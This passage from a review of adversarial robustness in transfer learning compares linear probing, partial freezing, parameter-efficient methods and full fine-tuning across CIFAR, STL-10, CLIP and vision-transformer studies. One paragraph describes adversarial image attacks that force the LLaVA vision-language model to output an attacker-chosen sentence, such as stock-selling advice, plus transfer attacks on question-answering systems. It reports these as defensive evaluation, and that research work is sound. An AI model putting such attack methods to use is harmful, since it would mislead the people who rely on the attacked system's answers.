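The loss of robustness is avoidable in principle. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a simple transformer that adapts to a new task by reading a few clean labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights or adding a new head. After adversarial pretraining, it approaches the best possible robust classifier for each new task. After standard pretraining it doesn't, even with unlimited data. Robust prediction needs more examples than ordinary prediction. The result concerns synthetic classes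 drawn from bell-shaped distributions, a very different setting from transferring a model from house numbers to photographs of animals.

### When labelled images are scarce

Against adversarial training with plenty of data, linear probing loses on robustness. Shafahi and colleagues also tried it with little data, by limiting the number of CIFAR-100 training images per class. They compared three methods:

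- adversarial training on the new task from scratch;
- adversarial fine-tuning on the new task, starting from the robust ImageNet network;
- linear probing on clean images, with the same robust ImageNet network frozen.

With very few images per class, linear probing had the highest clean and robust accuracy. As the number of images grew, adversarial fine-tuning overtook it on robustness but never on clean accuracy. Linear probing was also three times faster, because adversarial fine-tuning used three PGD steps to make each batch of adversarial examples. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, linear probing again gave the best overall performance.

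A plausible reason is overfitting. Robustness takes more data to learn than clean accuracy does, and a large network trained adversarially on a few images may be robust only on those images. A frozen backbone learned its robustness from ImageNet, and the small head is less likely to overfit. The appendix is unclear about whether adversarial fine-tuning also updated only the last layer. If it did, the experiment compares two ways of training a head and does not test full adversarial fine-tuning.

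Fan and colleagues' results on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images compared with CIFAR's 50,000, fit the same pattern. They took backbones trained with labels on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and trained new heads on clean images. For both sources, the resulting networks had 67% of the robust accuracy under AutoAttack that the same backbones reached after adversarial full fine-tuning. That share is larger than in Shafahi's transfers, though the attack and the comparison network also differ.

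### A false gain from deeper heads

A linear head on the robust ImageNet backbone correctly classified only 88.84% of the CIFAR-100 training images, which suggested that a more flexible head could do better. Shafahi and colleagues therefore inserted hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each between the backbone and the output. One hidden layer was enough to fit the training images perfectly. Accuracy on clean test images did not improve, and more layers sometimes lowered it slightly.

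Robust accuracy under PGD-20, however, went up with every layer, even on the standard backbone. There it was 0.00% with no hidden layers, 0.03% with one, 0.09% with two, 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five. A linear head on the robust backbone scored 15.21%, so five hidden layers trained on clean images seemed to provide nearly half as much robustness as adversarial training on ImageNet.

Shafahi and colleagues suspected that overconfidence was causing gradient masking. A head with hidden layers can fit every training image and then enlarge its class scores by scaling up each layer a little. This can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, so PGD stays near its random starting point, where the model usually still classifies the image correctly.

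They therefore repeated the attack with the CW loss, which compares raw scores and keeps a usable gradient no matter how large those scores get. Under CW-20, the standard backbone's accuracy fell back to 0.00%. The robust backbone kept its robustness under CW as the number of hidden layers grew.

The results on the standard backbone revealed the problem. On the robust backbone alone, a PGD score that rises with head depth could be mistaken for a real benefit of deeper heads. The linear heads in the main experiment seem less likely to have this problem, because their CW scores are close to their PGD scores or higher, and a head that can't fit all its training images has less opportunity to become overconfident.

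### Pretraining without labels

Linear probing became a routine robustness test in research on contrastive learning, which trains a backbone without labels. SimCLR, which most of this work builds on, randomly crops and recolours each image in two ways. Training pulls the features of the two versions together and pushes the features of different images apart. Adversarial variants perturb the versions to make their features differ as much as possible, then train the backbone to make those features similar. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a backbone that does well at this will support robust classifiers.

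A backbone trained this way has never had a classifier, so classification is a new task for it even on the same images. To measure its robustness, researchers train a linear head on clean images, a procedure they call "standard linear finetuning".

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, introduced a method known as ACL. It trains on clean pairs and perturbed pairs at once. Both share all convolutional weights, but each kind has its own batch-normalisation parameters, because clean and perturbed images produce features with different statistics. Whoever reuses the backbone has to pick one set. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a clean-trained linear head, the choice had this effect:

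| Normalisation parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| From the clean pairs | 91.02% | 0.20% |
| From the perturbed pairs | 79.76% | 30.31% |

Frozen convolutional weights therefore don't guarantee robustness. Training the head on adversarial examples didn't help the first model, which stayed at 0.28%. Loading the wrong set is an easy mistake to miss because it raises clean accuracy by 11 points.

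A year later, Fan and colleagues ran nominally the same test on ACL and got 42.87% robust accuracy, 12 points more than Jiang and colleagues had reported. They don't explain the difference, but they say they report the best possible model for every method, and selecting a model after the fact tends to raise its score. The two groups may also have trained their heads differently.

AdvCL differs from earlier methods in three ways. It perturbs the whole image, as a real attacker would, instead of the cropped and recoloured versions. It adds a version of each image that contains only its fine detail. It also clusters the images using features from a separate network and adversarially trains the backbone to predict each image's cluster, which gives the backbone some training in classification. In ablations, perturbing the whole image accounts for most of the improvement.

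Fan and colleagues ran both PGD-20 and AutoAttack at 8/255, so their results show how far PGD can be trusted on these models. All the heads below were trained on clean images. RoCL is an earlier contrastive method.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10: PGD-20 / AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 → STL-10: PGD-20 / AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 → STL-10: PGD-20 / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with labels | 44.40% / 42.22% | 30.45% / 22.26% | 23.63% / 19.54% |
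| RoCL | 39.54% / 28.38% | 28.18% / 18.65% | 21.93% / 12.39% |
| ACL | 42.87% / 39.13% | 31.80% / 25.29% | 26.32% / 21.75% |
| AdvCL | 50.45% / 42.57% | 35.80% / 25.74% | 30.35% / 20.86% |

Under PGD, AdvCL leads in every column by at least four points. Under AutoAttack, its lead shrinks to less than half a point in the first two columns, and ACL leads in the third. Fan and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running PGD with more steps and larger budgets, and AdvCL still led. But a check that uses only PGD could not have revealed the drop under AutoAttack. Contrastive pretraining with ACL or AdvCL still transfers slightly more robustness to STL-10 than adversarial training with labels.

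The gap between the two attacks also widens with transfer. For the label-trained CIFAR-10 backbone, accuracy under AutoAttack is 2 points lower than under the other attack on CIFAR-10 and 8 points lower on STL-10. Across all transfers to STL-10, the gap is 4 to 10 points. AutoAttack didn't exist when Shafahi's group ran its experiments in 2019. If their models behave similarly, the real robustness of those transfers could be well below the 10% to 23% in their table.

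Results with frozen backbones should also be kept separate from the "full finetuning" rows in the same papers, where every weight is trained on adversarial examples of the new task. Fan and colleagues left out clean full fine-tuning because, they say, it cannot preserve robustness, a claim they cite from earlier work and did not test. Adversarial full fine-tuning hides most of the differences between backbones. On CIFAR-10, all five pretraining methods they tested score between 46% and 50% under AutoAttack after adversarial full fine-tuning, whereas the same backbones range from 16.07% to 42.57% with clean linear heads. The weakest of them, an older ensemble method called AP-DPE, rises to 48.13% and overtakes the label-trained backbone. A high score after adversarial fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that the backbone had robustness to pass on. Adversarial full fine-tuning also takes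 about 24 times as long per epoch as training a linear head.

### Attacking the features or attacking through the head

More recent work mostly uses large transformers, and the choice of attack matters even more there. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) started from DINO, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on ImageNet. They made it robust with DeACL, which fine-tunes the backbone, or encoder, so that clean images keep their original features and attacked images get similar ones. Then they froze the encoder, trained linear heads on clean images, and ran two attacks at 8/255. The first ignores the head and moves the features as far as possible from their original values, and the second is ordinary PGD on the whole classifier.

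| New task | Clean accuracy | Attack on the features | PGD through the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL-10 | 97% | 83% | 23% |

Some algebra explains how the two attacks can differ so much. A linear head gives class $i$ the score $w_i^\top z$, where $z$ is the feature vector. If an attack changes the features by $\Delta z$, the gap between classes $i$ and $j$ changes by

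$$(w_i - w_j)^\top \Delta z$$

A large $\Delta z$ has little effect on the prediction if it is nearly perpendicular to $w_i - w_j$, and a small one can change the prediction if it points in the right direction. PGD through the head takes this direction into account, while the attack on the features maximizes only the size of $\Delta z$.

The same happened with other kinds of output. On ADE20k, where the model labels every pixel, the hardened encoder's overlap score fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when the attack targeted the features and to 0.01 when it targeted the output. In depth estimation, hardening the encoder barely helped against an attack on the depth predictions.

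Kowalczuk and colleagues think STL-10 does better than the other two datasets because its photographs come from ImageNet, on which they ran DeACL, while CIFAR's do not. This explanation agrees with the earlier evidence on similarity. The original DeACL experiments used CIFAR-10 at every stage, so they never tested robustness on a new dataset. Kowalczuk and colleagues' results may understate the encoder's robustness, because they trained it to resist changes of 4/255 but attacked it at 8/255.

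Some later work still assumes an attacker who sees only the public encoder. In the threat model of *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), attackers use the encoder to craft images meant to fool whatever classifier someone has built on it. This threat is realistic, but robustness to it does not guarantee robustness to an attacker who also has the head.

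### Frozen CLIP encoders

With CLIP, a frozen encoder can serve a new task without any head training, because text features for the class names take the place of a trained head. Two methods for making the image encoder robust are common. TeCoA trains it adversarially to classify labelled images. FARE needs no labels and solves the following problem, as *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) sets it out:

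$$\min_{\omega}\ \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| g_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x_i) - g_\omega(x_i+\delta_i) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $g_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is the original image encoder, which stays fixed, and $g_\omega$ is the copy being trained. The copy must map every perturbed image to the features that the original produces for the clean version. Since $\delta_i$ may be zero, clean images also keep roughly their old features, so a head built for the original encoder should still work.

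*Robust CLIP* (2024), the paper that introduced FARE, trained both kinds of encoder on ImageNet for two epochs and tested them on 13 other datasets with the first two attacks of AutoAttack. Standard CLIP averages 73.1% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. These are results for the FARE encoder trained at 4/255:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
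| ImageNet (used in training) | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% |
| STL-10 | 96.0% | 89.6% | 74.4% |
| Caltech (everyday objects) | 84.7% | 76.7% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 57.3% | 34.6% |
| Cars | 63.8% | 30.0% | 12.7% |
| Flowers | 58.1% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| Aircraft | 22.0% | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| PCAM (tissue samples, two classes) | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Average of all 13 new datasets | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

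At 4/255, the average score on new datasets is almost the same as the score on ImageNet, but results vary widely between datasets. The encoder keeps more than three quarters of its correct answers under attack on STL-10, but only about a fifth on cars and flowers. When classes look very different, the features can shift without changing the answer. Car models and flower species are more alike, so a smaller shift is enough to change it. The encoder may also have lost the detail needed to tell them apart. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's features much less sensitive to small variations in the pixels.

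The perfect robust-to-clean ratio on PCAM is meaningless because the accuracy is 50%, which is chance with two classes. Leaving PCAM out lowers the average at 4/255 from 32.4% to 31.0% and removes nearly all of FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA.

In the same experiments, a FARE encoder trained at 2/255 keeps 60.3% on CIFAR-10 when attacked at that budget and 25.9% at twice the budget. The mismatch between training and attack budgets in Kowalczuk's experiment could therefore account for much of its low scores. It probably doesn't account for all of the drop to 2% on CIFAR-10, but the encoders, methods and absolute budgets differ too much for a firm conclusion.

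A frozen encoder can also feed something much larger than a linear head. LLaVA is a language model that uses a CLIP encoder to answer questions about images. *Robust CLIP* replaced that encoder with a robust one without retraining the rest of the model. It then ran attacks for 10,000 steps at 4/255 to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as advice to sell stocks. The attacks succeeded on every image with standard CLIP and on none with encoders trained at 4/255. Forcing an exact sentence is harder than causing any mistake at all, so the attacks may still have changed LLaVA's answers.

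In a mild test, *Robust CLIP* also showed adversarial images made for standard CLIP to models with robust encoders, and the images no longer worked. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) repeated the test on question-answering systems at 4/255 and compared different sources for the attack. Images made with standard CLIP fooled systems with a FARE or TeCoA encoder about 1% to 2% of the time, while images made with a different robust encoder fooled them 6% to 12% of the time. These rates are low, but an attacker without access to the target succeeds several times more often by making the images with another robust encoder, and several are public.

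## Head-only training, partial freezing and full fine-tuning compared

Linear probing on a robust backbone preserves some robustness but often gives poor clean accuracy on the new task, and the usual remedy is to retrain more layers. Several studies have measured how much robustness this loses by retraining different parts of the same backbone. Each study keeps the backbone, task and attack constant, so any difference in its results comes from which parts were trained and how.

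### One layer, one block or the whole network

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a ResNet-56, a small network designed for CIFAR images, on CIFAR-100 using seven-step PGD at 8/256. They then trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images in three ways, updating only the last layer, the last block of 18 layers, or all 56 layers.

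Two of their attacks were white-box: seven-step PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step in the direction of the gradient's sign. For the black-box versions, they made adversarial examples on a DenseNet-121 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and tested the ResNets on them.

| Backbone and layers retrained on clean images | Clean accuracy | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Robust-to-clean ratio (white-box PGD) | Black-box FGSM | Black-box PGD |
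|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, last layer | 64.9% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 0.18 | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| Robust, last 18 | 84.6% | 26.2% | 12.5% | 0.15 | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Robust, all 56 | 91.4% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0 | 42.4% | 31.9% |
| Standard, last layer | 73.1% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0 | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Standard, last 18 | 91.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 0 | 41.1% | 24.6% |
| Standard, all 56 | 92.6% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 0 | 35.0% | 14.9% |
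| No transfer: adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 45.4% | 36.1% | 0.43 | 81.1% | 82.1% |

Retraining the last block instead of only the last layer raised clean accuracy by almost 20 points without lowering robust accuracy. The half-point rise under PGD is too small to be meaningful on a test set of 10,000 images. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy fell because almost none of the additional correct answers remained correct under attack. The model with the retrained block is still the better choice of the two.

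Retraining all 56 layers added another 7 points of clean accuracy but eliminated the robustness. Under white-box attack, the network did about as badly as one that started from standard weights.

With the last block retrained, the network kept 81.6% accuracy under black-box PGD, almost the same as a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself, but only 12.5% when the attacker had its weights. Davchev and colleagues conclude that robust low-level features are enough to resist the simpler black-box attacks. Given the 12.5% result, however, the black-box score shows only that adversarial examples made on this particular DenseNet transferred badly.

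How well adversarial examples transfer also depends on how much the two networks have in common. A standard backbone with a new last layer had no white-box robustness but scored 30.2% under black-box PGD. Retraining all its layers on CIFAR-10 cut that score to 14.9%, presumably because its features became more like the DenseNet's. The fully fine-tuned robust network scored 31.9%, but its lead over the fully fine-tuned standard network could reflect either some leftover robustness or features less similar to the DenseNet's.

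Davchev's group also ran the reverse experiment, freezing the lower layers of the standard CIFAR-100 network and adversarially training the last 18 on CIFAR-10. White-box PGD accuracy reached only 1.0%, and clean accuracy was 60.8%, about 30 points lower than when they trained the same layers on clean images. Adversarially training all 56 layers from the same starting point gave a PGD accuracy of 39.2%, so the low robustness came from the frozen standard layers rather than the training method. Siddiqui and Breuel found the same on the original task.

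Robust lower layers are necessary here but do not provide full robustness. With clean-trained layers on top of them, the model scored 12.5%, about a third of what adversarial training on CIFAR-10 achieved. The kind of adversarial training also mattered. When the source network was trained against FGSM instead of PGD, the three transferred models scored 0.0%, 2.4% and 0.0% under white-box PGD.

These results come from one small network and one pair of similar datasets, with a single result for each set-up. The attack was also short, at seven steps. A longer one could lower the 12.0% and 12.5% and might change their order, though it could not change the 0.0%. The experiment covered only three amounts of retraining, so it cannot show where between 18 and 56 layers the robustness disappears.

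### Robust accuracy can rise before it falls

In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested more of the range between head-only training and full fine-tuning. They divided robust Wide-ResNets into blocks, mostly of two layers each, and retrained the last $k$ blocks on clean images from the new task, starting from the robust weights. They transferred one network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and a smaller one from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They tested robustness with a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255.

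As Chen and colleagues retrained more blocks, clean accuracy kept rising, but robust accuracy rose only at first, then dropped quickly and ended near zero. They attribute the initial rise to better clean accuracy. An image that the network misclassifies without an attack will usually be misclassified under one too, so a head that gets many clean images wrong limits robust accuracy. Retraining a few late blocks raises that limit, and this gain outweighs the damage to the backbone's robustness until more blocks are retrained.

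They give exact results for three values of $k$ on the transfer to CIFAR-10. The last two columns give results for a modified form of fine-tuning, explained below.

| Blocks retrained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust-to-clean ratio | Clean accuracy, modified | Robust accuracy, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 | 83.22% | 25.23% | 0.30 | 83.72% | 26.29% |
| Last 6 | 86.92% | 25.38% | 0.29 | 86.87% | 27.95% |
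| Last 8 | 90.82% | 18.54% | 0.20 | 90.92% | 29.97% |

Going from four blocks to six raised clean accuracy by almost 4 points without reducing robust accuracy. Going from six to eight, about half the network, raised clean accuracy by another 4 points but lowered robust accuracy by 7.

On this task, a model can reach 90% clean accuracy without losing all its robustness. In the study, fine-tuning all layers with a weak penalty on feature drift, a method taken from Shafahi's group, reached 89.87% clean accuracy but only 0.22% robust accuracy. Freezing half the network gave clean accuracy about a point higher and robust accuracy of 18.54%.

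The best number of blocks to retrain probably depends on the task, and Chen and colleagues leave finding it to future work. On SVHN, in the set-up that preserved the most robustness, retraining five blocks gave 92.10% clean and 14.16% robust accuracy, compared with 94.86% and 11.52% for six. Anyone using a new dataset would have to try several values of $k$ and attack each model on held-out images.

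The modified method helps explain why robust accuracy falls. It relies on the Lipschitz constant of a layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If layer $i$ has the constant $\Lambda_i$, the whole network satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \le \Lambda_L \cdots \Lambda_2\,\Lambda_1\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

Robust frozen layers produce similar features for a clean image and its attacked version, but the retrained layers above them can magnify the small difference that remains. Chen and colleagues limit this with *non-expansive fine-tuning*. They divide the weights of each retrained layer by their largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch an input, and then multiply by a constant of at most 1.

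With eight blocks retrained, it raised robust accuracy from 18.54% to 29.97% and left clean accuracy unchanged. Robust accuracy now rose with each increase in $k$. Freezing fewer robust layers therefore doesn't have to cause the drop seen between six and eight blocks in ordinary fine-tuning. At least part of that drop comes from how clean training changes the unfrozen layers. However, robustness was tested only with PGD, and the gain might be smaller under AutoAttack.

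### Batch normalisation in the frozen layers

Freezing a network's weights doesn't freeze the running mean and variance in its batch-normalisation layers, and Chen's group measured how much these statistics matter. The layers' learned scale and offset, called the affine parameters, do stay fixed in the frozen part of the network.

One variant of the experiment froze the running statistics in that part too. A separate variant froze the affine parameters in the otherwise retrained blocks. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs.

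| Transfer and blocks retrained | Neither frozen | Affine parameters in retrained blocks frozen | Statistics in frozen part frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10, 8 | 91.17% / 14.36% | 90.70% / 17.41% | 90.86% / 14.89% | 90.84% / 18.54% |
| CIFAR-10 → GTSRB, 6 | 93.02% / 30.22% | 92.13% / 32.22% | 89.29% / 32.22% | 88.94% / 34.53% |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN, 6 | 95.29% / 3.88% | 95.16% / 4.90% | 95.24% / 9.22% | 94.86% / 11.52% |
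| CIFAR-10 → SVHN, 5 | 93.47% / 4.71% | 93.41% / 5.64% | 92.92% / 12.45% | 92.10% / 14.16% |

Freezing both gave the highest robust accuracy in every row. On SVHN with six blocks retrained, it tripled robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. Most of the gain came from freezing the running statistics. Freezing them made little difference between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, presumably because the photographs in the two datasets are so similar that the averages hardly change. On GTSRB, freezing the statistics lowered clean accuracy by almost 4 points.

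These effects can be larger than that of changing the number of retrained blocks. On SVHN, retraining five blocks instead of six raised robust accuracy by less than 3 points in the last column, while freezing the statistics and affine parameters added 8 to 9 points. Freezing the statistics in the *retrained* blocks was impractical because the networks then had trouble converging.

### Training few parameters does not preserve robustness

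Vision transformers usually have no running statistics to worry about. They offer more choices between linear probing and full fine-tuning, because many people adapt them with parameter-efficient methods, which train a small set of added or selected parameters. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared four such methods with the two extremes:

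- **Adapters** are small trainable modules inserted into each layer.
- **LoRA** adds a trainable correction to some of the attention weights. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few parameters.
- **Bias tuning** trains only the constants that the network's layers add to their outputs.
- **Visual prompt tuning** (VPT) feeds extra trainable vectors into each layer alongside the vectors for the image patches.

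All four methods also train a new head. The backbones were a ViT-B and a Swin-B, two large vision transformers adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. The paper is best known for its adversarial fine-tuning results, but it also trained every method on clean images, and these scores come from the clean-trained models. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

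| Method | ViT-B, Caltech256 | Swin-B, Caltech256 | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 80.02% / 6.41% | 87.89% / 0.16% | 97.58% / 9.57% | 98.66% / 0.92% |
| Adapters | 85.59% / 9.65% | 87.35% / 3.90% | 97.65% / 8.15% | 98.68% / 4.26% |
| LoRA | 84.85% / 6.49% | 87.24% / 1.49% | 97.80% / 21.58% | 98.49% / 13.51% |
| Bias tuning | 86.66% / 4.09% | 88.49% / 0.79% | 97.95% / 9.35% | 98.80% / 7.06% |
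| VPT | 85.27% / 8.96% | 86.61% / 11.50% | 97.51% / 10.22% | 98.39% / 14.62% |
| Linear probing | 82.85% / 32.72% | 85.01% / 47.10% | 89.57% / 19.87% | 90.33% / 21.91% |

On Caltech256, the dataset of everyday objects, linear probing kept the most robustness, beating the next best method by 23 points on the ViT and 36 on the Swin. Its clean accuracy was within 4 points of the best method's. On the ViT, full fine-tuning was both less robust and less accurate on clean images than linear probing.

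The parameter-efficient methods mostly resembled full fine-tuning. Bias tuning trains a tiny fraction of the parameters, but on Caltech256 it left the ViT less robust than full fine-tuning did. VPT changes no backbone weights, yet its robust accuracy on the Swin was only a quarter of linear probing's. All these methods alter the features inside the network, whereas linear probing leaves them unchanged. Hua and colleagues also say that linear probing preserves robustness because it doesn't distort the robust features. The number of trainable parameters is therefore a poor predictor of how much robustness will survive.

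Freezing the features hurt performance more on CIFAR-10, where linear probing's clean accuracy was about 8 points below every other method's. With the ViT, LoRA was also more robust than linear probing, but a lead of less than 2 points under a ten-step attack is weak evidence. With the Swin, linear probing was still the most robust, 7 points ahead of VPT. Hua's group suggest that a linear head can't adapt ImageNet features well enough to CIFAR-10. That fits the earlier transfer results, in which robustness survived better when the two datasets were similar.

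Image size isn't an obvious alternative explanation. Hua and colleagues built the model to enlarge CIFAR images itself, so the attacker could only perturb the original 32×32-pixel images.

The scores depend on several experimental choices. The attack budget was twice the one used in pretraining, so all the scores would probably be higher at 4/255. Each method had its own search over learning rates, so part of the difference between methods may come from how much the selected rates changed the features. The paper reports AutoAttack results only for adversarially fine-tuned models. In Fan's experiments with clean-trained linear heads, accuracy was up to about 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. A drop of that size would still leave linear probing well ahead on Caltech256, but it could reorder the methods on CIFAR-10.

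There is good evidence that the linear-probing scores come from robust pretraining. When Hua's group used versions of the two transformers with standard ImageNet pretraining, robust accuracy stayed below 2%, even though they trained the heads on adversarial examples.

Two comparisons from 2025 do use AutoAttack, but both trained models on adversarial examples from the new task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested linear probing and full fine-tuning on 40 pretrained backbones, five of them robust, and found full fine-tuning best overall. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that full fine-tuning gives much better robustness on a dog-breed dataset if it starts from a robustly trained head. Neither result supports full fine-tuning on *clean* images as a way to keep a backbone's robustness.

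### The same comparison from standard backbones

If updating every weight always made networks more fragile, it should do so for standard backbones too. Two studies found the opposite.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) adapted eight ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet to a range of new datasets, using both linear probing and full fine-tuning for each model. Seven of the models were pretrained without labels and one with labels, and none was adversarially trained. Attacks tailored to each image lowered accuracy by an average of 60% relative to clean accuracy after linear probing, and by 49% after full fine-tuning. Universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image, lowered it by 49% and 43%, respectively.

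Full fine-tuning also changed which models were most vulnerable to per-image attacks. After linear probing, the backbones that lost the most accuracy to these attacks on ImageNet also tended to lose the most on the new tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.79. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.12. For universal perturbations, it stayed high after full fine-tuning, at 0.88. The difference between 0.79 and 0.12 is large, though eight backbones are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

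To find out whether the backbone or the head was responsible for the loss of accuracy under attack, Çağatan and colleagues measured how far an FGSM attack rotated the vector of class scores and divided this by how far it rotated the feature vector. A high ratio means the head amplifies changes in the features. After linear probing, this ratio explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss between models. On CIFAR-10, SwAV, a method that learns by clustering images, had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. After full fine-tuning, the ratio explained 5% to 52% of the variation. One possible explanation is that a linear head has to rely on the fixed features, including ones an attacker can easily exploit, whereas full fine-tuning can change the features to suit the task.

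Some of the gains look implausibly large, however. SwAV's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM rose from 19.4% with linear probing to 79.9% with full fine-tuning. FGSM is a weak attack because it takes only one gradient step, so it can overstate robustness. Davchev's fully fine-tuned network scored 19.9% under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD.

In *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison with a ResNet-18 on seven datasets. They used ten-step PGD at a budget they write as 0.5, and also tested the fully fine-tuned networks with AutoAttack at the same nominal budget. They also fully fine-tuned a *robust* ResNet-18 on clean images. Alphabet is a dataset they made from noisy letters. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is clean accuracy.

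| New task | Standard backbone, head only: PGD | Standard backbone, full: PGD | Standard backbone, full: AutoAttack | Robust backbone, full: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 86.45% / 3.38% | 89.78% / 15.70% | 1.04% | 86.02% / 75.44% |
| NICO (animals and vehicles) | 91.03% / 10.34% | 94.27% / 28.33% | 5.57% | 92.31% / 83.93% |
| Flowers | 87.98% / 8.23% | 91.98% / 27.86% | 11.35% | 86.23% / 77.98% |
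| Cars | 41.90% / 0.12% | 81.25% / 18.57% | 2.46% | 61.87% / 45.49% |
| Food | 58.59% / 0.74% | 78.93% / 22.30% | 0.20% | 70.48% / 44.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.48% / 0.00% | 95.54% / 1.34% | 0.41% | 95.78% / 66.10% |
| Alphabet | 59.60% / 0.00% | 99.94% / 2.90% | 0.00% | 99.94% / 99.31% |

Full fine-tuning of the standard backbone gave higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy under PGD than head-only training on all seven datasets, so Zhang and colleagues recommend it for standard backbones. But the fully fine-tuned networks' average robust accuracy fell from 16.7% under PGD to 3.0% under AutoAttack, slightly below the head-only networks' 3.3% under PGD. The paper doesn't report AutoAttack results for the head-only networks, which would presumably also score lower than under PGD. Full fine-tuning may therefore still be better, but most of its apparent robustness came from the weakness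 of PGD.

A comparison between methods can also depend on when training stops. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a standard ViT-B on clean images and tested its robustness throughout training, using 15-step PGD at only 1/255. On Caltech256, robust accuracy climbed to about 25% after some 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% by the end. Clean accuracy grew fastest early on, reaching roughly 90% within 1,000 steps. Full fine-tuning, bias tuning, LoRA and adapters all followed this pattern, though robust accuracy declined slightly more slowly with LoRA and adapters.

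Li and colleagues also scored seven methods on the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy each reached during training. Bias tuning did especially well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Compacter, a compressed form of adapter, did well on Caltech256 and on a dataset of bird species. Linear probing was not the best method on these harder tasks. In Hua's results on Caltech256, by contrast, linear probing from a robust backbone beat every other method by more than 20 points. The budgets differ, but the contrast makes sense because leaving the features unchanged preserves robustness only if they were already robust.

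On CIFAR-10, Zhang's fully fine-tuned robust network scored 66.10% under PGD, whereas Davchev's scored 0.0%. Zhang's result seems to contradict the finding that full fine-tuning removes robustness, but the perturbation budget probably accounts for much of the difference. Under Zhang's attack, even an ordinary network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 kept 57.33% accuracy. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks score zero at 8/255, so his attack must be much milder.

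The 66.10% was also measured only with PGD. Switching to AutoAttack cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 57.33% to 18.61%, and might lower the robust network's score too. Still, under the same PGD attack, the robust backbone averaged 70.4% across the seven datasets after full fine-tuning, compared with 16.7% for the standard one. Adversarial pretraining can therefore leave some protection against very small perturbations after full fine-tuning on clean images, even if little or none remains at 8/255.

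## Varying how far fine-tuning moves the backbone

Each layer is either frozen or not, but fine-tuning can also update every weight and move the features a little or a lot. Hua and colleagues argue that linear probing does better because it leaves the robust features undistorted. If they are right, full fine-tuning should lose more robustness the further it moves the features, and very little if the movement is small enough. Few studies have varied the amount of movement directly. The clearest results for an adversarially trained backbone on a new task come from the 2019 paper by Shafahi and colleagues.

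### A penalty on feature drift

Shafahi and colleagues train every weight on clean images but add a cost for changing the features:

$$\min_{w,\theta}\ \ell(z(x,\theta),y,w)+\lambda_d\,\|z(x,\theta)-z(x,\theta_r^*)\|_2$$

As in linear probing, $z$ is the features and $w$ is the head's weights, but here the backbone's weights $\theta$ can move away from their robust values $\theta_r^*$. The second term is feature drift, scaled by $\lambda_d$. Setting $\lambda_d=0$ gives full fine-tuning, and a very large $\lambda_d$ makes the method behave much like linear probing.

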